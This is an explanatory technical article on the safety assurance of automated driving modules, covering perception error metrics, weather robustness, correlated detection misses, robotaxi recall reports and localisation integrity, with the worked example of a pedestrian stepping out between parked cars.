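# Safety assurance of perception, prediction and the other modules of automated driving systems

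## How a driving system is divided into modules and how its safety is argued

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task, within stated conditions, without a human driving. In most such systems, the driving software is divided into modules, each with a defined job, inputs and outputs. Perception finds what is around the car, localisation finds where the car is, prediction forecasts what other road users will do, planning chooses a path, and control follows it. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz et al., 2026) describes this modular chain as the current state of the art, with machine learning increasingly used within each module. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, describes much the same chain in self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. The main alternative is the end-to-end system,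 which learns the whole mapping from sensor data to driving.

Safety assurance is the work of showing, with reasons and evidence, that an ADS is acceptably safe. The modular design complicates this because an error in one module passes through several more steps of software before it can cause an injury, and those steps can make the error worse or harmless. One approach is to set a separate robustness standard for each module, especially perception and prediction. Robustness is how well a module maintains its required performance when conditions or inputs differ from those its developers used to build it. A competing approach is to judge only what the whole vehicle does.

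### A pedestrian steps out

A car drives at 50 km/h along a city street with parked cars on its right. Twenty-three metres ahead, a pedestrian steps out from between two of the parked cars. The modules of the car's driving system begin passing data from one to the next. Engineers call the data passed between two modules an interface. Autoware's developers publish the interfaces of their open-source driving system, so we can use them to follow the scene almost field by field.

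Cameras produce images. Lidar measures distance with laser light and produces a point cloud, the set of points in space from which the light bounced back. Radar measures range and speed. At this stage a pedestrian is only some pixels and a cluster of points about as tall as a person, not yet identified as a pedestrian.

Localisation uses satellite and motion-sensor readings to estimate the car's position, orientation and speed, which it passes on to other modules. It often also compares camera or lidar data with a detailed map. Zhang and colleagues point out that cars need lane-level precision in localisation. The sensors measure the pedestrian's position relative to the car, so the system needs an accurate position for the car itself to place her on the roadway rather than the pavement.

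Perception turns the points and pixels into objects. In Autoware's *Perception component design*, detectors find objects in the current frame and give each a class, such as "pedestrian" or "truck". A tracker then gives each object an identity number and estimates its velocity. A track is the record of one object over time, with its estimated position, speed and class. Prediction uses the tracks and the lane map to estimate the paths each object may follow over the next few seconds.

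Planning receives a list of objects in a fixed format, which Autoware's *Perception* gives in full. The entry for the pedestrian might look like this, with invented values in the real fields.

| Field | What it holds | Value for the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Object ID | The tracker's number for this object | 417 |
| Existence probability | The chance that there is an object here at all | 0.97 |
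| Classification | One or more of twelve labels, each with a probability | Pedestrian 0.91, bicycle 0.06, unknown 0.03 |
| Position, velocity, acceleration | Estimates, each with a covariance (a matrix of how uncertain the figures are) | 23 m ahead, 2 m right of the car's path, moving left at 1.4 m/s |
| Shape | A box, cylinder or polygon, with dimensions | Cylinder, 0.6 m across |
| Predicted paths | Several possible futures, each with a confidence | Crosses: 0.7; stops at the edge of the lane: 0.3 |

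ROS, the software framework on which Autoware runs, defines a message called *PredictedPath* that contains a list of positions, the time step between them, and a confidence from 0.0 to 1.0. The format specifies only the range of the confidence value. If a predictor assigns 0.7 to a path in which a pedestrian crosses, whether seven in ten such pedestrians actually cross depends entirely on the predictor.

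Planning receives cruder data alongside the object list. Autoware sends it every lidar point that is not part of the ground, without class or speed, and a grid of the surroundings in which cells hidden from the sensors are marked "unknown". If the detector fails to recognise the pedestrian, her points may still reach the planner as an unclassified obstacle. Before she appeared, the grid marked the gap between the parked cars as unknown, meaning that somebody could step out of it.

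The planner computes a trajectory from all this, plus the map, the route, the traffic signals and the car's own state. In Autoware's *Planning*, the trajectory is a sequence of points, each with a position, speed and acceleration, and a separate validator checks it before it goes to control. In this example, the speeds along the trajectory would fall from 13.9 m/s to zero just short of the pedestrian.

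Control translates the trajectory into commands. Autoware's *Control component design* explains that the controller outputs a target steering angle, speed and acceleration in a form that does not depend on the make of car. An adapter then looks up the pedal or brake value that produces, for example, a deceleration of 6 m/s² in the particular vehicle. The controller can allow for a delay in the brakes if engineers have measured it beforehand, but the developers add that the effect of delay "cannot be completely eliminated", especially when speed changes suddenly, as in an emergency stop.

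### Twenty-three metres

Whether the car stops in time comes down to a short sum. Let *v* be the speed, *t* the delay between the pedestrian's first step and the moment the brakes bite, and *a* the deceleration. The stopping distance is then

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), this car travels about 7 m during a 0.5 s delay before it starts to slow. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 16 m. The total is about 23 m, so the car stops with no margin.

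Each further half-second of delay adds about 7 m to the stopping distance. A braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres, so with a delay of 1.0 s instead of 0.5 s, the car is still doing about 33 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian.

The half-second has to cover the capture of a frame, detection, any extra frames the tracker needs for a usable velocity, the forecast, the new plan and the build-up of brake pressure. A delay in the detector adds as much stopping distance as an equal delay in the brakes. Prediction can shorten that distance. If a pedestrian is in plain view at the kerb, a correct forecast that she is about to cross lets the planner brake before she moves, and half a second of warning saves 7 m. A planner that slows down beside blind spots also shortens the distance, by reducing *v*. So a figure such as "perception must confirm a pedestrian within 0.2 s" has no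 meaning for safety until the speed, the braking and the delays everywhere else are fixed.

### Why engineers divide the task

Developers divide the system this way largely because it makes the engineering easier to manage. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, lists the usual advantages: teams can develop their modules independently, each module can draw on an established field such as computer vision or robotics, and engineers can trace the car's errors to the module that produced them. In the pedestrian scene, they would check the object list in the log. If entry 417 is missing, the fault lies in perception or its sensors. If the entry is correct but the trajectory still runs through that object, the fault lies in a later module. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) adds that engineers can replace one component without changing the others. In Autoware, for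 example, users can swap the rule-based planner for a learned one, and the outputs keep the same form.

Ullrich and colleagues describe how fixed interfaces between modules also help with safety assurance, because engineers can assure each module on its own and later update it without assuring the entire system again. This works only if each module meets its specification, which they acknowledge is in doubt for learned components. Unless a learned component makes no errors, something else has to monitor it and step in.

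Dividing the system into modules also has drawbacks. Errors in early modules carry through to later ones. Kapse gives the example of a misread traffic light that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Interfaces between modules also lose information. A detector that outputs a box and a label leaves out the rest of the scene, which is sometimes the part that matters. Ullrich and colleagues compare two roads with similar drivable free space ahead of the car. One is a motorway with a queue in the right-hand lane. The other has a school on one side and a waiting school bus on the other, at the hour when lessons end. A careful driver would drive well below the limit on the second road, but a map of free space doesn't show the reason to slow down.

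Their deeper concern is feedback between modules. In the textbook design, information flows one way, from perception through prediction to planning. In newer designs, planning can also influence prediction (if the car pulls out, the other driver will probably brake), and an understanding of the situation can steer perception. Every value that crosses an interface can then lie within its permitted range while the feedback still leads the system as a whole to behave badly. They argue that assuring each module separately is no longer enough for such designs.

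Engineers also disagree on where the modules end. Autoware places prediction inside its perception component, Ullrich and colleagues treat it as a central part of trajectory planning, and Kapse groups it with decision making in a separate step. Autoware's learned planner uses the tracks from before prediction as well as the usual object list. Anyone writing a standard for "prediction" must therefore first specify which software it applies to.

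### Terms for the safety argument

The field deals with two kinds of safety problem. Functional safety, the subject of the standard ISO 26262, is freedom from unreasonable risk caused by faults in hardware or software. For example, the camera's picture might freeze, so that the car drives on with an image of an empty street. Functional safety is about detecting this fault and responding safely. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of ISO 21448, is freedom from unreasonable risk when nothing is broken but the function is not good enough. For example, the camera and software might work exactly as built, but the detector misses a pedestrian because she is carrying a large cardboard box that hides most of her body. The box is a triggering condition, a circumstance that exposes a weakness in the function. A learned perception module can pass every check for faults and still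 have many such weaknesses.

How much such a weakness matters depends on the operational design domain (ODD), which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive. An operator might restrict a shuttle to daylight driving on streets with a 30 km/h limit. Its stopping distance is then about 10 m instead of 23 m, assuming the same delay and brakes, so a detector whose range is too short for the faster car may be adequate for the shuttle.

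One of the two forms of test is the open-loop test, in which engineers score a module's outputs on recorded data and those outputs do not affect what happens next. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) reports an open-loop test from the British company Five, whose researchers built a method that infers where other vehicles are heading and scored it on four urban scenarios from two sets of recorded traffic. The recordings supply the ground truth, the correct answer against which the output is judged.

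In a closed-loop test, in simulation or on the road, the system's actions change what it meets next. Hawasly and colleagues show a case from the driving simulator CARLA in which a lidar detector misses a vehicle and the simulated car then hits it. An open-loop test would have counted the same miss as one more error, without showing that it could cause a collision. The team also replaced the detector with a perception error model, which needs less computation because it takes the true positions from the simulator and reproduces the detector's typical mistakes. The model missed the vehicle too. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to run very large numbers of closed-loop tests without simulating every laser pulse, but one example scene cannot show how well the model reproduces rare errors.

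A safety case combines such results into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains the term in nearly the same words. For the street with the parked cars, part of the argument might be that a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in time for any pedestrian who steps out 23 m or more ahead. This claim rests on two premises, that the brakes reach 6 m/s² on every road surface in the ODD and that braking starts within 0.5 s of the pedestrian's first step. Brake measurements support the first premise, and timing logs support the second. A critic could then challenge either premise, perhaps by asking whether the brakes reach 6 m/s² on wet leaves or whether the car reacts within 0.5 s to a pedestrian carrying a cardboard box.

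### Three things a separate standard could mean

People who call for a separate robustness standard for perception or prediction may have quite different things in mind.

Each module may need a separate measure with a threshold. For perception, this could be the share of pedestrians that the module confirms within 0.2 s at distances up to 40 m, with one minimum for daylight and another for rain. For prediction, it could be the gap between the module's stated confidence that pedestrians will cross and the share who do, with a maximum permitted value. Such a threshold must allow for error, since no perception system is error-free. Autoware's developers list "error-free recognition" as a non-goal for the perception component. It is hard to decide how many misses of each kind are acceptable.

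They may want a separate kind of evidence, with or without a numerical limit. A manufacturer would then have to show how perception behaves in rain, at dusk and with unusual pedestrians, separately from the record of how the car drove. An assessor could judge whether that evidence is convincing without comparing it to a fixed limit.

Or they may want a separate clause in a standard or law that names the module and places a duty on whoever builds or sells it. Any of the three can exist without the others. A company can hold its perception team to a strict threshold that no law mentions, and a law can require only "appropriate" testing of perception without specifying a measure. An argument for one may therefore not support another. The stopping-distance calculation, for instance, is a fairly good reason for each company to set its own limits on delay, but a poor reason to write one limit into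 law for every car, because the right limit depends on the car's speed and brakes.

### The view that only behaviour should count

The opposing view is that a standard should cover only whether the vehicle drives safely and leave its internal design to the manufacturer. On this view, pedestrians care about whether the car stops, not the existence probability it assigns to an object.

This view has good technical support. Zhang and colleagues stress that an attack which fools one component need not harm the vehicle, because the error has to persist through sensor fusion and every later module before it changes how the car moves. Hawasly and colleagues draw on safety researcher Nancy Leveson's argument that reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe system. Parts that all meet their specifications can still combine badly, and a system with a weak part can be safe if the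 others make up for it. The unsettled boundaries between modules also support this view, since a rule for the prediction module would favour designs that have one.

Regulators have leaned towards requirements on the behaviour of the whole system. The UN rules for automated driving adopted in June 2026 require performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In the United States, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes work on requirements for autonomous vehicles' behaviour on the road, and the rulemaking agenda of the Office of Management and Budget lists a plan by the road safety agency NHTSA to test the "behavioral competencies" of the whole system. The UN approach covers more than behaviour, however. NHTSA's *Notice and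 Request for Comment* (2026) lists a valid safety case among the requirements of the UN draft, and the meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs describes the drafts as relying more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Evidence about a single module can be included in the safety case even where no clause explicitly requires it.

It is hard to judge a driving system only by its behaviour, because testers can observe so little of it. Hawasly and colleagues favour judging the system as a whole, but they call doing so by road testing a "seemingly impossible task", because the range of situations is enormous and the rare ones matter most. Updates add to the difficulty. If only the behaviour of the whole vehicle counts, then changing the detector puts every earlier test result in doubt, at least in principle.

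Two cars that both stop for the pedestrian at 23 m get the same result in a single track test, even if one had much less margin. Suppose the first car would also have stopped for her at that distance in drizzle, with a box hiding half her body, while the second confirmed her in the last frame that still left room to brake. Defenders of behavioural testing would vary the rain, the box and the distance until the second car failed. Defenders of module standards would fail it because its perception confirmed her too late. They disagree about which method finds more of the bad cars, and at what cost.

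## Perception: objects missed, invented or misread

Perceiving the pedestrian who steps out from between the parked cars takes five steps: sensing, detection, classification, fusion (combining evidence from different sensors) and tracking. Many designs fuse sensor data before detection, and one neural network often does several steps at once, but the same kinds of error occur in all these designs.

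### From sensor readings to tracks

Each kind of sensor fails in its own way. Cameras lose contrast in fog and at night, while fog leaves radar largely unaffected. In fog, rain and snow, lidar pulses return weaker, droplets and flakes add reflections, and fewer points land on each object, as *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) summarises. Lidar can lose more data in its internal processing, which measures the intensity of the returning light over time and usually keeps only the clear peaks. *Fog-FWL* (2026) found that in dense fog this step discards most of the returns from objects, so light reflected from a pedestrian may reach the sensor but never be passed to later modules.

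The detector draws a box around each likely object and gives it a confidence score. Developers set a threshold, and the system drops boxes that score below it. If the pedestrian's box falls below the threshold, she is a missed object, or false negative. If the detector reports a person where there is only a shadow, that is a false object, or false positive, which engineers often call a ghost. The car can fail to brake for a missed object or brake needlessly for a ghost. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups some errors of distance and speed with missed objects, because they also make a dangerous scene look safe.

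False detections, or ghosts, are also dangerous. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for SMIRK, an experimental emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in simulation. Its developers rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard but noted that the human driver could still brake. The driver can do almost nothing if the system brakes for a ghost. An ADS has no driver to brake for a missed pedestrian.

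A detector can also find an object and give it the wrong class. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, show a chair on the road that their software labelled "other-vehicle" with high certainty. The car would probably still avoid the chair, but it might also wait for the chair to move. Repeatedly changing an object's class can do more harm than consistently giving it the same wrong one, as the fatal Uber crash of 2018 showed.

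Fusion requires the exact position and orientation of the sensors relative to one another. If a camera has turned by one degree since calibration, an object 23 m away appears about 0.4 m to one side of its true position. At five degrees the error is 2 m, enough to make a pedestrian at the edge of the car's path appear to be in the middle of it or well clear of it.

The tracker predicts where each known object should be in the new frame, matches the new detections to those predictions and corrects its estimates. A detection that matches nothing starts a new track. To keep ghost objects out of the object list, a tracker usually reports a new object only after it has been detected in several frames, which can make detection late. At ten frames a second, two extra frames take 0.2 s, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 m.

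An error in estimated speed can matter as much as an error in position. The pedestrian in the example is 23 m ahead of the car, 2 m to the right of its path and walking towards that path at 1.4 m/s. If the car kept its speed, it would reach her in about 1.7 s. She would have walked 2.3 m by then and would be in its path. If the tracker has so far estimated only half her true speed, a simple forecast places her 0.8 m short of the path at that moment, and the planner may not brake.

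Finally, the tracker can lose an object it was following. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) tested this in simulated motorway driving by making the vehicle ahead vanish from perception for more than 0.4 s. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object. Braking began 0.6 s late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision.

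### What the usual scores measure

To score a detector, engineers compare its boxes with the ground truth. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, use the standard rule. They take the area where the predicted box and the labelled box overlap and divide it by the total area that the two boxes cover. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU), and a value of at least 0.5 counts as a match. A matched box is a true positive (TP), a box without a match is a false positive (FP), and a labelled object without a match is a false negative (FN). Two scores follow:

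precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. The miss rate is one minus recall. If a set of images contains 100 pedestrians and the detector draws 95 boxes, 90 of which each match a different pedestrian, precision is about 0.95, recall is 0.90 and the miss rate is 0.10.

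Both scores depend on the confidence threshold, so a miss rate means little without it. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. Cascade R-CNN missed 1.2% of the pedestrians with no threshold and 10.8% with a threshold of 0.75, while ALFNet missed 7% and 61%.

Average precision does not require choosing a threshold. As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops, and average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this figure over all object classes, and mAP50 is the version that requires an IoU of at least 0.5. However, a car runs at one chosen threshold, and a high mAP does not guarantee good results at that threshold.

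Averaging over objects also hides which objects were missed. Suppose that two detectors each miss 50 of 1,000 pedestrians, so both have a recall of 95%. The first misses people standing on distant pavements, and the second misses people in the road less than 30 m ahead. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to build a safety case for perception, notes that missing a vehicle may be hazardous close to the car but harmless far away. The distance at which a miss becomes hazardous depends partly on the planner. *PEM* (2023) argues that no perception metric carries over easily to every driving policy, because different driving styles need different things from perception. Researchers have therefore proposed metrics that weight each error by its effect on driving.

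A detection can count as a correct match and still be dangerously wrong. A predicted box has an IoU of 0.5 if it contains the whole pedestrian but is twice as large as it should be, or if it covers exactly half of her and nothing else. A planner that steers around the smaller box might hit the half of her outside it. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) therefore calls a pedestrian detection safe only if the predicted box strictly contains the labelled one. That rule also needs a limit on box size, because a box as wide as the street could satisfy it.

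Average accuracy barely reflects whether software detects rare objects. *ReinSeg* (2026) counts only 87,499 points on unfamiliar objects among the 193,879,969 lidar points in the validation set of STU, a dataset that Nekrasov and colleagues built to test software on such objects. Software that labelled every point as ordinary would be right 99.95% of the time but would detect none of these objects.

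### Five misses in a row

Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 10% of frames. At ten frames a second, five misses in a row leave a pedestrian undetected for half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 m. If each miss is independent of the others, the probability of five in a row is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

Now suppose the detector finds nine out of ten pedestrians in every frame and never finds the tenth, because of an unusual posture. The miss rate per frame is still 10%, but the probability of five misses in a row is also 10%, which is 10,000 times higher. Real detectors will often fall between these two cases. If 5% of pedestrians have a posture that the detector misses nine times in ten, and it misses the others in 5.8% of frames, the overall miss rate is again 10% and the probability of five misses in a row is about 3%. A test that pools unrelated images gives the same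 10% miss rate in all three cases.

Good evidence exists for such lasting causes. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors missed pedestrians more often when their legs were straight and close together, when their elbows were straight, or when they were seen from the side. Hiding the lower body impaired detection more than hiding the head or upper body. A pedestrian who steps out between parked cars is side-on to the oncoming car, and a bonnet may hide her legs, and neither condition will change much in half a second.

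This problem also affects requirements that engineers derive from a safety target. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) considers an aircraft braking system that must recognise no-entry signs during taxiing. The software checks twelve successive images and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least six of them. From a target failure probability below 0.0002 per taxi operation, Pai derives a permitted miss rate of 10% per image. This rate meets the target if misses are independent, because the probability of missing a sign in seven or more of the twelve images is then about 0.00005. If one lasting cause were behind all the misses, the probability of failing to confirm the sign would be near 10%, or 500 times the target.

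Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. He argues that the independence assumption is used only to set the requirement, and that engineers must then verify the system on realistic, correlated data. This is reasonable as long as the verification covers whole sequences, since a system could meet the 10% limit on single images and still fail on one sign in ten.

SMIRK's developers required that, in 99% of runs of five consecutive images taken at ten frames a second, the system miss any given pedestrian within 80 m in at most 20% of the frames, or one in five. A separate requirement limits the miss rate within 50 m to 7%. A detector that only just met that limit would break the sequence rule even if its misses were independent, because about 4% of runs would contain two or more misses and the rule allows only 1% of runs to fail. If a lasting cause made each miss persist through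 a whole run, 7% of runs would fail.

A tracker can bridge short gaps in detection by predicting where the object is. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. With a 10% miss rate, fourteen independent misses in a row would almost never happen. But if a lasting cause hides the car, fourteen misses in a row are as likely as one, and the tracker only delays the failure.

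Simulations support this. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) varied how often a car detected the vehicle in front and the length of the gaps between detections. Raising the detection rate prevented more collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect. A perception standard that sets only a miss rate per frame would therefore omit the more important factor, gap length, at least for following another vehicle.

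### Weather, failing sensors and unfamiliar objects

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five camera-based detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the BDD100K dataset and tested them on real photographs of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset, ACDC. Compared with clear weather, mAP50 fell by at most 3% in fog, by 16–24% in snow, by 19–35% in rain and by 50–63% at night. The clear-weather baseline came from BDD100K, so the drops also include any effect of different cameras and streets.

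At night, mAP50 for YOLO11m, the detector that did best in clear weather, fell from 0.83 to 0.65 for cars, from 0.64 to 0.42 for people and from 0.63 to 0.06 for trucks. But the night images contained only 22 trucks and 57 buses, against 2,000 cars and 829 people. Because the average gives each class equal weight, nearly three-quarters of the overall fall comes from those 79 large vehicles. The fall for people is smaller than for trucks but is based on more evidence. Recall for people fell from 0.55 to 0.36 while precision hardly changed, so the detector missed many more people without a matching rise in false reports.

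Mahin and colleagues also checked whether the detectors' confidence scores matched the share of detections that were correct. For the three YOLO detectors, the average gap stayed below 0.03 in every condition. For DETR, which has a different design, it grew from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. A small gap is useful to a planner that relies on each object's existence probability, but the gap is calculated only from reported detections, so it does not account for people the detector missed.

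Adding lidar changes which conditions are hardest. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) applied simulated weather at five severity levels to nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. These are the mAP scores, in per cent, of three detectors at the highest level.

| Condition | DETR3D (cameras only) | CenterPoint (lidar only) | BEVFusion-MIT (both) |
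|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered data | 34.3 | 56.3 | 66.9 |
| Fog | 17.1 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rain | 14.9 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Snow | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Sun glare | 18.7 | 54.3 | 56.3 |
| Night | 2.0 | 56.3 | 62.1 |

The camera-only detector performs very poorly in simulated night, but the combined one loses less than five points because the simulation darkens the images and leaves the lidar data unchanged. All three detectors fail in snow at the highest level. Their losses are far larger than those Mahin and colleagues measured in photographs of real snow, and depend on how much snow the researchers chose to simulate. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) warns that robustness benchmarks differ in how they corrupt the data and how severely, so their published results serve only as context for one another. A regulator who wanted to set a minimum score for snow would first have to specify the snow conditions.

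A detector that combines sensors can also do worse than a single-sensor detector when one of its sensors is missing. Zhang, Wang and Zuo found that BEVFusion-MIT's score fell from 66.9 to 56.2 without cameras and to zero without lidar, although a camera-only detector scored 32.6 on the same data. The combined detector could not use the camera information without lidar. The researchers then redesigned the fusion step and removed one sensor or the other from half of the training samples. The new version scored 32.8 without lidar and did slightly better than the original when both sensors were present. *MambaFusion* (2026), another detector whose training included missing sensors, kept 85.2% of its mAP without cameras and 67.3% without lidar.

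A sensor that sends bad data can be as harmful as one that sends none. According to *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026), sensor failures and calibration drift can lower the scores of leading camera-lidar systems by 5 to 16 percentage points on a task that combines labelling points and separating objects. Such a system may do worse than one good sensor alone. A second sensor therefore adds safety only if the fusion step can detect when the first one's data is unreliable and stop using it. Several problems can also occur at once. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a simulated stop sign, partly hidden by a tree in extreme weather, that the perception system could not detect reliably from one moment to the next.

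Perception can fail on unfamiliar objects even in perfect weather with every sensor working. Nekrasov and colleagues cite an estimate that road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014. For the STU dataset, they placed objects such as chairs, buckets and surfboards on quiet roads and recorded them with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras. They then tested whether software trained on ordinary traffic could identify the lidar points that came from these objects. The best of the five methods they tested reached an average precision of 5.17%.

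A year later, *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) raised that figure to 61.31% on the same hidden test set. The new method found 25.58% of whole objects, slightly less than the 26.14% found by one of the older methods, counting an object as found if the predicted and true points overlapped by at least half. But it raised far fewer false alarms. The published scores imply that about two in five of the objects it reported were real, against about one in 90 for the older method. On the public validation set, the new method found 50.5% of the objects, about twice its result on the hidden set, which is a good reason to keep some test data away from developers.

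A car would not necessarily hit the other three-quarters. Its software may label a chair as a vehicle and still steer around it, and a planner that also receives unclassified lidar points may stop the car for an object that has no label.

### Three recalls

When a manufacturer recalls a product for a safety defect, it must send a report to NHTSA. Three of these reports concern robotaxis that failed, or may have failed, to detect something.

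NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) covers 270 vehicles from the robotaxi company Zoox. On 8 May 2025 in San Francisco, a person on an electric scooter ran into a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the fallen rider. Zoox says a vehicle that is stopped or moving at less than 0.5 m/s may in rare cases proceed "without continuing to detect" a person lying next to it. The only detail added in the entry for the cause is that the vehicle may not detect a person at certain places immediately beside it. Zoox had updated all the vehicles in use on public roads by 21 May.

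This case would hardly affect a typical detection score, because the pedestrian's posture and position are uncommon and the car is barely moving. The miss rate for pedestrians at distances up to 40 m could be excellent and still not cover this case.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes how an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene on 20 June 2026. Smoke obscured the scene, and there were no cones around it. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and later reversed under guidance from a remote operator. Nobody was hurt. The recall covers 105 vehicles whose software, according to Zoox, "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at active emergency scenes. Zoox left the entry for the cause blank. *Zoox Issues Software Recall Because Its Robotaxis May Be Confused By Smoke* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the recall came soon after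 NHTSA had called on companies to improve how their cars respond in emergencies. Smoke has no clear edges to put a box around, so precision and recall for detecting vehicles and pedestrians do not measure whether a car recognises it.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (NHTSA, 2025) covers 1,212 vehicles whose software had led to collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had cited seven such collisions, and Waymo told it of nine more. None caused an injury. Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected the barrier or how it then reacted, and marks the cause as not reported. Some of the cars may have detected the barrier correctly and then responded badly, but the filing does not give a number. Regulators considering separate standards for each module therefore cannot tell from the filing how many of the sixteen collisions a stricter perception test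 would have prevented.

### A correct answer exists, at a price

Perception is easier to test than most of the driving task because a pedestrian's position and speed at the moment of measurement are fixed, whatever the car does afterwards. Engineers can record a scene once, establish the correct answer and score every later version of the software against it. When the prediction module forecasts where the pedestrian will go, there is not yet a correct answer to compare the forecast with.

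Producing the ground truth takes a lot of work. For STU, three annotators spent about four hours labelling each scene and two more refining it, and they checked one another's labels. They started from the output of existing software, which is a common way to save time but can carry the software's mistakes into the ground truth. Nekrasov and colleagues told the annotators to leave doubtful points unlabelled, and the scoring ignores those points, as well as objects more than 50 m away or with fewer than five lidar points. These rules are sensible for comparing methods fairly, but they remove some of the hardest cases. The 50 m limit is also shorter than the distance a car at motorway speed needs to stop.

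Bad weather makes labelling even harder, because an annotator working from a foggy image cannot mark a pedestrian whom the fog hides completely. Panwar and Varshney (2026) point out in *FogDrive* that real fog also comes mixed with changes in light and traffic, and that researchers can record its density but not choose it. They therefore built about 660 scenes in the CARLA simulator, each in a clear version and at three densities of fog, with the same labels throughout. The labels include pedestrians hidden by the fog, although both the pedestrians and the fog are simulated. In their experiments, adding radar to cameras and lidar improved detection at every density.

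## Localisation and maps: bounding the position error

An error in the car's estimated position, estimated heading or stored map can make the planner place a pedestrian on the pavement when she is in the road, even if perception has correctly measured her position relative to the car.

### Combining satellites, motion sensors and a map

*Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019) gives the accuracy of ordinary GPS as 1 to 5 m under open sky. Motion sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and software uses these measurements to estimate how far the car has moved since its last known position. Each error carries over into the next estimate, so the result drifts. Map matching looks for the position and heading at which lidar or camera data best fit the map.

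*Integrity as a Control Problem* (Maharmeh, Resende and Nashashibi, 2026) describes one way to combine motion sensors, lidar and satellite positioning. The motion sensors predict how the car has moved since the last lidar scan. Software uses this prediction to correct the new scan for the car's own movement, then aligns the scan with a map that it builds as the car drives. It uses the remaining mismatch to correct the predicted position. A Kalman filter, an algorithm that weights each source by its stated uncertainty, then combines the result with the satellite position to produce one position and heading, with a covariance.

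*Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Neish and Manning, 2022) points out that map matching works poorly on open rural roads, where there is little to match, while satellite positioning works poorly between tall buildings, which give map matching good landmarks. Motion sensors keep the position estimate going when these methods are unreliable.

A scan can also fit the map well but leave the position uncertain. Between two long plain walls, for example, the scan fits equally well anywhere along them. *LP-LIL* (2026), a localisation method for lidar and motion sensors, therefore checks how much of the scan lies near mapped points, how many points it can pair, and whether the pairs fix the position in every direction. If these checks keep failing, it stops using the stored map and tracks the car's movement from recent scans and the motion sensors.

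### Alert limit, protection level and integrity risk

A car cannot measure its position error as it drives, because that would require knowing its true position. Aviation engineers faced the same problem with aircraft landing on instruments, and they put a bound on the error instead.

The alert limit is the largest position error at which an operation is still safe, and engineers fix it in advance. The protection level is a bound that the system calculates as it runs, and the true error should exceed it only with a very small, stated probability. In its simplest form, the protection level is *K*σ, where σ is the reported standard deviation and *K* depends on the stated probability. For normally distributed errors and a probability of 10⁻⁸, *K* is 5.73.

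Integrity risk is the probability of a dangerous error without a timely warning. In *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) define it as the probability that the system declares its position available while the true error is beyond the alert limit and no effective warning arrives within the permitted time. Maharmeh, Alsayed and Nashashibi (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Integrity of Localization Systems* that some researchers instead use the term for the probability that the error exceeds the protection level.

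The two definitions can give different results. With an alert limit of 0.5 m and a protection level of 0.3 m, a true error of 0.4 m breaks the bound, but the car is still within tolerance. A true error of 0.6 m puts the car in danger without warning. If the protection level rises to 0.7 m, the system must declare its position unavailable, even if the true error is only 0.1 m.

### From lane width to alert limit

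A car 2.0 m wide, centred in a lane 3.5 m wide, has 0.75 m on each side. A heading error uses up some of this space, because a car that is slightly turned takes up more width. Reid, Houts and colleagues give a rule of thumb:

*δ* + *lψ* ≤ *A*

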